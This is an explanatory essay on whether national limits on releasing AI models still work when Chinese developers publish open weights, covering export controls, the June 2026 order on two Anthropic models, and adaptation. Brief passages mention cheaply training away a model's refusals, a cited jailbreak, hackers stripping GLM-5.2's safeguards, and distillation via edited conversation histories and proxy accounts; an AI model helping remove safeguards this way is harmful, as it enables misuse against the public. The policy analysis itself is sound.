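# National limits on AI release when other countries publish open-weight models, and domestic adaptation as the fallback

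## What release limits control, and how foreign open-weight models change the problem

A release limit is a national rule, or a developer's own decision, that stops or restricts the publication of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or access to it. Governments consider such limits because capable models can help users find and exploit software flaws, and later ones might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A limit works best when the country that imposes it is the only source of such models. Since January 2025, however, developers in China have published a series of models that anyone can download and that come close to the best American ones. Some people conclude that a country can now only adapt, by making its society less vulnerable to capabilities that anyone can get. Others argue that restrictions still delay access, influence other governments and preserve leverage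 through control of chips.

### Open and closed models

A language model consists mostly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that are set in training and determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief on Chinese models, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Most such models are not fully open source, because few developers also share their training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

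Because every request to a closed model passes through the developer's service, the developer can monitor use, filter answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that the American company Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026 to comply with a government directive. Nobody can withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded, even if the developer deletes its own download page. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, points out that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

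Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) already cited work showing that small teams could do this cheaply, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for a leading Chinese model of September 2026 at a few thousand dollars of computing. A licence cannot replace the safeguards, because it restrains only firms that the developer can find and sue, not anonymous attackers.

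Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and running it requires a powerful server with several graphics processors, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which a government can regulate. But a well-funded criminal group or foreign state can run its own copy. Closed models can also leak. The weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered them to researchers on request.

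### Five instruments

Arguments about "restricting AI" often run together five kinds of measure that bind different people.

A limit on publishing weights bars a developer from posting a model for download or requires it to get a licence first. It binds developers within the country's jurisdiction, but not foreign ones such as a company in Beijing. The nearest American precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring a licence to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. BIS would presumptively grant licences for a list of favoured countries and refuse them for the rest. American export regulations do not apply to "published" software, so, as the National Law Review explained, the rule did not control the weights of published open-weight models. It restricted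 transfers of unpublished weights but did not stop a developer from publishing its own. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the agency formally rescinded the control on weights in November 2026.

Developers enforce limits on who may use a closed model through their own service, whether they or the government set those limits. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities, it gave access only to selected organisations. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) puts their number at about 200. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those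 on Anthropic's staff. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

An access limit of this kind binds the developer and, through it, every customer, but it does not affect people willing to use a different model. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, offered its new GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the directive, and published the full weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai advertised the model with "no regional limits", as quoted by SemiAnalysis, and the US government could not suspend it. GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute for Fable 5, which it trailed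 in the test of office work cited in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

Domestic bans on using foreign models bind government agencies, contractors and companies that obey the law. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The House report of November 2026 goes further. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, it proposes banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration has discussed a milder rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but Hindustan Times' *Trump administration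 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have so far not restricted the Chinese developers themselves. These measures address dependence on a foreign supplier and hidden flaws in its products. They do little about attackers, who do not follow procurement rules, and nothing about users in other countries. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* notes that restrictions could protect American companies at home while ceding users abroad.

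Compute controls cover the chips, the chipmaking equipment and the rented data-centre capacity that developers need to train and run large models. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 and has widened them several times. The latest extension, in force since 19 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in third countries instead of importing them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. A data centre that installed its chips long ago can also need a licence if it later takes on such a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule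 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

These controls can hamper a foreign developer before it has a model to publish, which a limit on publication cannot do. They bind exporters, data-centre operators and anyone else who handles the covered technology. Smugglers evade them, and they do not cover chips that Chinese firms make themselves. Mint reported in the summer of 2025 that banned chips worth $1bn had entered China since April, and that Huawei's own chips matched the best from Nvidia, the leading American designer, in some respects, though in smaller volumes. Nor can the controls stop people from using a finished model once its weights are public, since anyone with enough hardware outside the controls can run it.

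Some measures aim to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation costs less than reaching the same ability independently. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that others had tried to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the company's response, which included a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. Such defences restrict account holders whom the developer can identify. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which hide who is using a model. The defences also cannot recover outputs that have already been collected, or stop a competitor from reaching the same ability through its own research.

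Governments can also penalise foreign developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that Washington could sanction Chinese companies it found guilty of theft by distillation. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, Washington had not added any developers to the Entity List in response to the allegations. American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to the foreign organisations on that list. Z.ai is already listed and still publishes weights, so a listing may deprive a company of hardware and customers without changing what it releases.

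None of the five lets the US government forbid a Chinese company from publishing a model. Compute controls and defences against distillation can delay the model or make it weaker, but only the developer or the Chinese government can keep it private.

### Changing capabilities and adapting to them

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort these measures by describing harm from AI as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to various users (diffusion), one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider effects. For example, a criminal might use a new model to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The first harm occurs if an email gets him into the company's systems, and the wider effects begin when he sells what he finds there.

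Measures that act on the first two steps are called "capability-modifying" because they change which capabilities exist or who can get them. Limits on publication and access act on diffusion, while compute controls and defences against distillation act on development abroad. Domestic bans on foreign models fit less neatly, because they reduce diffusion only among law-abiding users. Adaptation acts on the later steps. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected negative impacts from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. In the example, the company might train its staff to recognise such emails and let only a few employees open sensitive files. Neither measure requires anyone to withhold the model. Bernardi and colleagues compare the distinction between capability-modifying measures and adaptation to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing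 for the warming that happens anyway.

They expected capability-modifying measures to lose force even without a deliberate campaign of open releases, because a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Training GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate; two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford to build a capable model, a rule has to cover more of them. They also thought some countries would probably remain permissive, but still concluded that adaptation should complement restriction. Claiming that adaptation is the only option left would require a further argument that restriction now achieves little.

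### How Chinese developers became the main source

In 2023 the dependence was reversed, and many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, which Meta had released with open weights. Public perception shifted on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 under a licence that allowed almost any use. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in American stock-market history.

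Other Chinese developers followed quickly. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 and Z.ai published GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues record that by September, Alibaba's Qwen family had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 63 per cent of the new modified models on the site derived from Chinese ones. Download counts are a rough guide to use, since nobody can see what happens to a copy afterwards, but they agree with the other signs. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service in July and released the weights on the 27th, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. TechNode reported a further release on 5 November in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

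Chinese developers have at least two reasons to publish the weights of their best models. One is reach. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups how an open release could attract investors and talent, and that foreign developers who build on a Chinese model may later buy Chinese cloud services. The other is the shortage of chips. A developer needs chips both to train a model and to serve its users, and Mint judged in 2025 that serving was the tighter constraint. Moonshot acknowledged complaints that K2 was slow. If the weights are public, hosting companies abroad can run the model on Nvidia chips that the developer cannot buy. If this explanation is right, American compute controls have encouraged open release, which is a problem for anyone who wants both fewer chips in China and fewer Chinese models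 in circulation.

Competition within China also encourages companies to release open weights. The head of the Chinese technology company Baidu had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues link the reversal to pressure from successful open models.

Sources disagree about how far the Chinese state directs open release. The House Homeland Security Committee calls it a deliberate government strategy to make other countries dependent, and cites state investment in developers that run at a loss. Meinhardt and colleagues also find long-standing official support, but mostly through a favourable environment, and they think DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct help. Alibaba's conduct in 2026 fits a commercial explanation better. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6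 only through its API, which Webster attributes to its large cloud business, which can serve users itself and wants to. Alibaba resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, but asked outside hosts for a share of revenue. Moonshot's licence for K3 likewise requires hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before commercial use. These companies publish because it makes money, or because they hope it will, and they could stop. Beijing could also stop them, and Webster thinks it has not yet settled how to balance openness against control.

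### Where a limit on weights would change anything

The leading American developers already keep their best weights closed, though no law requires it. A law against publishing the weights of Claude Mythos 5, for example, would prohibit something Anthropic has not proposed to do. OpenAI has published the weights of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which in December 2025 was the highest-ranked American open-weight model on one popular leaderboard, below 22 Chinese releases. Webster's claim that American companies keep even their trailing models closed is therefore a little too strong.

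A legal limit on releasing weights therefore has an effect only if a developer would otherwise publish them. In the United States, it would affect firms that release open models below the frontier and any that might try to match the Chinese ones. The House report calls for more such firms, and its first group of recommendations concerns building an American alternative. According to Digital Trends, about 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon, had signed a letter against sweeping restrictions on downloadable models by late July 2026. Limits on access to closed models have a more immediate effect, because they determine who may use the most capable systems during the months before an open-weight model catches up.

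The dispute is about how much delay a restriction adds and whether a society can adapt well enough without it. Foreign developers need time to build a capability, so part of the wait would occur anyway, and the restriction causes only the rest.

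## The argument that national release limits no longer prevent access

Sceptics of national release limits think that these limits already delay access only slightly, and that the delay will shrink further. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks of AI justify extraordinary measures, including bans on selling some models. *Model Panic* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends open-weight models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts much of the same reasoning but wants to keep some limits. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely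 by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

### The premises

Together these writers supply most of the following argument.

1. Capable models do not depend on a scarce physical material. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the core techniques for building AI systems are well known.
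2. Foreign developers soon match the leading models, and some publish their weights. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and what the public can get at "at most a few months".
3. Once one developer has reached a capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so more organisations can supply it each year. Toner builds her case on this point.
4. A national limit binds only suppliers at home. As the R Street Institute sees it, such a limit may only settle who can use a capability easily and who has to find another way to it.
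5. A government could close those other ways only with measures that become more intrusive and less effective over time.
6. The delay that a limit still causes is too short to justify its cost.

The conclusion is that a country can only adapt.

The first five premises support a narrower claim, that a national limit cannot permanently stop a capability from spreading. The conclusion that "only adaptation remains" also requires the sixth premise, about the value of a short delay, and none of these writers quite asserts that premise. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that adaptation should be the urgent priority if restriction delays the spread by a few months at most, but they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Toner thinks it is valuable that the best models now stay private for months or years before open equivalents appear. The R Street Institute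 comes closest to the strong conclusion, arguing that restricting a model fails to contain the capability and also drives customers to foreign suppliers. If both claims were true, a limit would do harm and have no benefit.

The R Street Institute's main evidence comes from the weeks after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. In that time, the institute says, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its Fugu system, which also coordinates several models, matched Mythos and the later Fable. If these reports are right, a skilled team can get the capability by combining weaker models that are already public, without waiting for a foreign developer to build a model as good as Mythos.

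The evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that the limit on Mythos achieved nothing. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos found serious flaws in programs such as Firefox and OpenBSD, and flaws are easier to find when the searcher knows they exist. Security firms also have expertise that many attackers lack. The claim about Fugu comes from the company that sells it.

### Why a given capability gets cheaper to reach

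Toner distinguishes two policy targets. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice break into the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Building the most advanced model costs more each year because the leading developers keep using more computing power, but once someone has reached a level of performance, reproducing it gets cheaper over time. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

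*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains how both trends can hold at once. Better hardware lowers the price of computation, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. More developers can therefore afford to train a model to a given level (the access effect), and every developer, including those with the largest budgets, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The leaders can stay ahead while the abilities they had a few years earlier spread to everyone else.

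A hypothetical example illustrates the two effects. Suppose training a model to a certain level costs C today and the cost halves every h years, so that after t years it is C × 2^(−t/h). If C is $100 million and h is one year, the cost after three years is $12.5 million. A company that can spend only $5 million can reach that level after h × log₂(C/$5 million) years, or about 4.3 years. After three years, a leader that still spends $100 million gets eight times as much effective computing as the original level required, or 32 times as much if it has quadrupled its budget.

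A government can restrict frontier models by concentrating on a few large companies, but to keep a fixed dangerous capability out of circulation, it has to watch more companies every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She places AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on infrastructure among the fixed capabilities, because a terrorist who can already make a pathogen doesn't need the best model available.

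An opponent could answer that the spread of older capabilities does no harm so long as defenders have better ones. For example, a hospital could use this year's best model to find and fix the flaws that attackers will find with last year's. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and she considers it one part of preparing for a capability. It works only if the hospital, or whoever supplies its software, uses the better model and installs the fixes.

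Falling costs show that a capability will spread, but not that it will spread within months. In the invented example, the small company needed more than four years. The gap that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is short because a handful of well-funded developers, mostly in China, reach a capability soon after the leaders and then publish the weights. If those developers stopped publishing, falling costs would still let other organisations train such a model themselves, but it would take longer.

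### How much a limit adds to the wait

Let H be the date on which home developers would release a capability without a limit, and F the date on which a foreign developer first publishes the weights of a model that has it. Without a limit, people get the capability on the earlier of the two dates. With a limit that holds indefinitely, they get it on F. The limit therefore delays access by max(0, F − H), which is F − H if home developers would have released first and zero otherwise.

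Suppose that, without a release limit, a home developer would publish a model in month 6, and that two foreign suppliers, A and B, will publish equivalent models in months 10 and 18. The limit delays access by four months. If A decides to keep its weights private, the delay grows to twelve months, although the home government has not changed its rule. The table adds a third case, in which A publishes before the home developer would have, and a fourth, in which that early supplier withdraws.

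| Foreign suppliers | Access without a home limit | Access with a home limit | Caused delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in month 10, B in month 18 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| A withdraws, B in month 18 | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| A in month 5, B in month 18 | Month 5 | Month 5 | None |
| Early supplier A withdraws, B in month 18 | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

If foreign company A publishes in month 5, the home limit alone does not delay access. A's withdrawal alone delays access by only one month, because the home developer publishes in month 6. If both hold back, people wait until month 18. A home limit can therefore become important when a foreign company stops publishing, and lose its value again when another starts. Such a withdrawal is plausible, since the R Street Institute notes that Beijing appears to be considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most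 advanced models. As training gets cheaper, though, the number of suppliers rises and the withdrawal of any one of them matters less.

If some foreign developer will eventually publish a model with the same capability, a national limit cannot postpone access beyond that date, F. But the limit still delays access whenever F is later than H, the date on which a home developer would otherwise have published. The objection that "they will get it anyway" applies to a policy that promises to keep a capability from terrorists permanently, but not to one that promises to keep it from them until a certain date, unless they could have got it from someone else by then.

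If the developer of a closed home model never meant to publish its weights, a ban on publishing them adds no delay. A limit on who may use the model through the developer's service does delay access, and H is then the date the service would have opened to the public. But a closed service keeps its safeguards and monitoring, so a dangerous user may gain less from its opening at H than from the publication of weights at F.

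The formula also assumes that F does not depend on what the home country does. This may be false, because foreign developers learn from home models by building on open weights such as Llama's or through distillation. If a limit takes away something supplier A relied on, A may publish in month 13 instead of month 10, making the delay seven months instead of four. Even if A would have published first, in month 5, a limit that set A back by four months would delay access for everyone until month 9, although the simple formula gives a delay of zero.

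A limit could also bring F forward. If it led A to publish in month 8, the delay would be two months. Alvin Wang Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that American attempts to deny China technology may have pushed Chinese developers to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry and then give their models away. As evidence, they note that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. That does not show what the gap would have been without the controls, so it cannot settle whether the controls sped up or slowed down China's developers.

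### Foreign availability in American law

American export law has dealt with a similar problem, called "foreign availability", since at least the 1970s. Exporters complain that a control only hurts American companies when buyers can get the same goods from foreign competitors. Congress and successive presidents have treated this as a reason to limit controls, but have kept the power to impose them anyway.

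A 1977 U.S. statute limited the president's power to control goods that he found to be available without restriction from foreign sources, in significant quantities and comparable quality. He could control them only if he determined that he had adequate evidence that the absence of controls would harm national security. If he imposed controls, he had to open negotiations with the governments of the supplying countries to try to end the foreign supply. In terms of the arithmetic above, Congress presumed against a control once F had passed, and it required a president who imposed one anyway to try to change F.

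A president could easily set such a test aside, as Clinton did for encryption. Clinton (1996), *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, an executive order of 15 November, moved encryption products towards Commerce Department control. He determined that exporting them could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and declared that the foreign-availability provisions of the Export Administration Act of 1979 would therefore not apply to them. He also said that the facts about foreign supply could not be disclosed publicly or reviewed in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to.

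Kapoor and Narayanan cite the encryption controls as a warning. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and it proposed requiring companies to build in a way for officials to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The case is good evidence that controls on software can be burdensome and hard to sustain. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect while they lasted, because we can't tell from their eventual repeal how long foreign users waited for strong encryption products. Besides denying foreigners access, Clinton wanted to promote "key recovery", an arrangement for regaining access to encrypted data. Export controls could give companies a reason to accept it whether or not foreigners had other suppliers.

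The law in force today is milder than the 1977 test. In the policy statement of the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018), at section 4811 of title 50 of the US Code, the U.S. Congress found that when one country alone controls items "widely available from foreign sources", its controls are generally "less effective" in preventing people from acquiring them. Congress said that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, and it described controls that several countries apply together as the most effective. It did not specify how much less effective unilateral controls are, or require officials to estimate the delay that a control would cause.

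The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied this reasoning to model weights. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability and set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It did not control models below the threshold, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control "would be ineffective". It required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the threshold to any country. BIS thought that foreign developers could not easily produce such models, since training one took thousands of advanced chips, many of them made with American technology. On that view, a scarce physical input exists, at least at the frontier, which contradicts the first premise of the argument against limits.

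BIS exempted open weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now", mentioning small safety research groups and small translation software firms. The exemption was provisional, and BIS promised continued monitoring of the risks of open models and the difference in ability between open and closed ones, which NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had recommended in July 2024.

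BIS also required no licence for a closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, as judged by the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert the weaker weights. As open models improved, including foreign ones, this threshold would have risen and the control would have stopped applying to more closed models. If a Chinese developer had published an open-weight model more powerful than every American one, the control would have covered nothing. Without this exemption, the 10²⁶ line would have become the kind of fixed threshold Toner warns about, because every year more developers could have afforded to cross it.

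Bureau of Industry and Security officials intended the rule to delay the worldwide spread of these models' weights, giving them time to understand each generation and develop protections. They did not expect the rule to contain the models permanently, and they openly admitted that controls on models behind the frontier would fail.

The rule was never really tested. Companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but BIS gave up enforcing it that month. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the agency promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. A legal analysis on Mondaq found in July 2026 that no such notice had appeared. The text, including the control on weights, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, so officials could have revived it without making a new rule. Under the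 Commerce Department's regulatory plan, the replacement would formally rescind the old rule. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that BIS should have submitted even the announcement of non-enforcement to Congress.

### The order of June 2026

While that rule was not being enforced, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by letter on 12 June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign. According to Mondaq, the letter, which the government never published, required an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the models.

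A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mondaq reported later that month that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. The R Street Institute says that both models were offline worldwide for 18 days, which fits Fable but understates how long most users lacked access to Mythos.

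Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the day after the order and published the weights three days later. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order, along with a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro and Sakana's Fugu Ultra, which the company advertised as free of export-control risk. Sakana's advertising and the exact launch date of GLM-5.2 may well have been responses, but GLM-5.2 itself cannot have been, because training a model of that size takes more than a few days. It would have appeared at about the same time without the order, so it shows that a foreign supplier already existed, not that the order created one.

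GLM-5.2 also did not fully replace what the order had taken away. The R Street Institute puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models but does not name the test. According to Mondaq, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models, judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity, the field that worried the Commerce Department. R Street reports that security researchers found GLM-5.2 close to leading American models on tests of finding software flaws, and that hackers on Russian-language sites discussed how to remove its safeguards. On CAISI's overall measure, though, no downloadable model matched Fable 5 by the time Fable 5 returned. For most of the public, the order therefore delayed access to that level of ability by about as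 long as it lasted.

Some also claim that the order sent customers to Chinese suppliers. The R Street Institute argues that users turn to other options whenever the United States makes its models harder to get or less reliable, and gives GLM-5.2 as an example. The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to many different models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55 per cent to 33 per cent between January and June 2026.

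Most of that period came before the order. If the fall was steady, it was roughly four percentage points a month, so a loss of two or three points in the last 18 days of June would have continued the trend. The figures do not show whether the decline sped up after 12 June. Chinese models had been gaining for much longer. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the most-used models in 2026. That percentage covers a different set of models from the figure in Dawn's report, so the two cannot be combined.

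Price is a more likely cause of the long decline. Dawn notes that closed models were becoming more expensive, and the R Street Institute says GLM-5.2 costs about a fifth as much as the leading American models. OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market, because it attracts developers who want to switch between models and does not count requests that customers send directly to Anthropic or OpenAI.

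The order may still have damaged trust. Haitham Mengad, who runs a company that makes music with AI, told Dawn that losing Fable made him realise how much he depended on it, and he called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that an American power to switch models off overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them, according to Mondaq. Companies and governments that acted on the warning would change their contracts over the following months or years, so the effect would not appear in usage figures from June. Lasting harm is plausible, but the evidence so far consists mostly of what people said in the weeks after the order.

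### Whether enforcement has to keep escalating

Kapoor and Narayanan make a further objection that would hold even if limits worked for a while. To keep a capability out of reach, a government would have to restrict open-weight models as well as its own developers' best models, and then access to capable closed ones. That would require a licensing system giving officials continuing authority over which models companies may release. They ask whether supporters of limits would also accept restrictions on researchers moving between countries, and they expect demands for new powers to grow with each advance unless supporters say where they would stop. In their account, AI would need a stricter regime as models improved, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years, and the same demand would return with later digital technologies.

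They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. The Commerce Department acted on a possible jailbreak, burdened Anthropic and its customers, and issued the order in an unpublished letter. Other measures followed within weeks. According to Dawn, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new model, GPT-5.6, but Mondaq reports only that the company accepted approval rights over certain customers.

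Defenders of modest limits can reply that the pressure to escalate comes from trying to prevent access permanently. A government with that aim has to close every new route as it opens. A government that wants only to keep a capability from spreading for six months can let the limit lapse when an equivalent foreign model appears, because the limit no longer delays anything. The 2025 rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one worked this way, and would have removed models from control without a new decision to deregulate. Toner supports limited, targeted efforts to delay wide availability, which she says would lengthen the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when a dangerous capability is foreseen and when it becomes widely available. When she presses people who speak of nonproliferation, she finds that many want only this kind of delay, such as a year or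 two before developers release new capabilities openly.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this reply. They consider voluntary government testing before release a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and chip export controls a modest one, though far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from the public. Some restrictions in the history they recount were also narrowed or lifted. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The encryption controls ended, and the Commerce Department partly reversed its order on Fable and Mythos within three weeks.

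Release limits therefore risk escalation but do not make it inevitable. The risk is greatest when a government does not say which capability it is restricting or what would end the restriction. The 2025 rule had a published threshold, and anyone could have worked out which event would release a model from control. The June 2026 letters never appeared in the Federal Register, so a customer who had lost access to Fable 5 could not look up what would end the restriction.

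## The reply that a delay is still worth having

The value of a release limit that delays access by a few months depends on what people do with those months. Defenders of limits disagree about how much time to aim for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states for as long as they can. Toner expects those capabilities to spread anyway and wants to give society more time to prepare.

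### Denying access or gaining time

Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposal on the controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological materials from people who would misuse them. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, so a seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Chips could also check their own location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. Developers would guard unpublished weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the best spies of a rival superpower, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. Companies would also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive help, so that a virologist with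 a legitimate need could still get it.

Most of this does not apply to a foreign open-weight model, because its weights are already public and users can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival power. They suggest an international agreement against releasing models as capable as an expert virologist. Until China joined such an agreement, the plan would depend mainly on tracking chips, and Toner calls chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

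Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and say it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner reads the proposal as an attempt to deny access indefinitely. That goes further than what they say, but they give no end date, and a worldwide register of chips would be a strange thing to build for a delay of a few months. Both sides think time is useful, but they disagree about how much surveillance and control it justifies.

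Toner's adaptation buffer runs from when people can clearly foresee a capability to when it becomes widely available, so it grows if forecasting improves or diffusion slows. Her example of forecasting is trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because the warning was already clear.

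An earlier warning doesn't deprive anyone of access to a model, but it helps only if the people who receive it believe it and start work, and some forecasts will be wrong. Toner suggests using the time to teach the operators of power grids and similar systems what attacks to expect, build the newest AI abilities into security software before attackers get them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and storing protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

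### When a few months matter

Suppose researchers warn that AI models will soon be able to break into the software that runs hospital equipment. Repairing or replacing the software will take A months, and attackers will be able to get such a model in B months, both counted from the warning. If A is greater than B, the hospitals are exposed for A − B months; otherwise they are ready in time.

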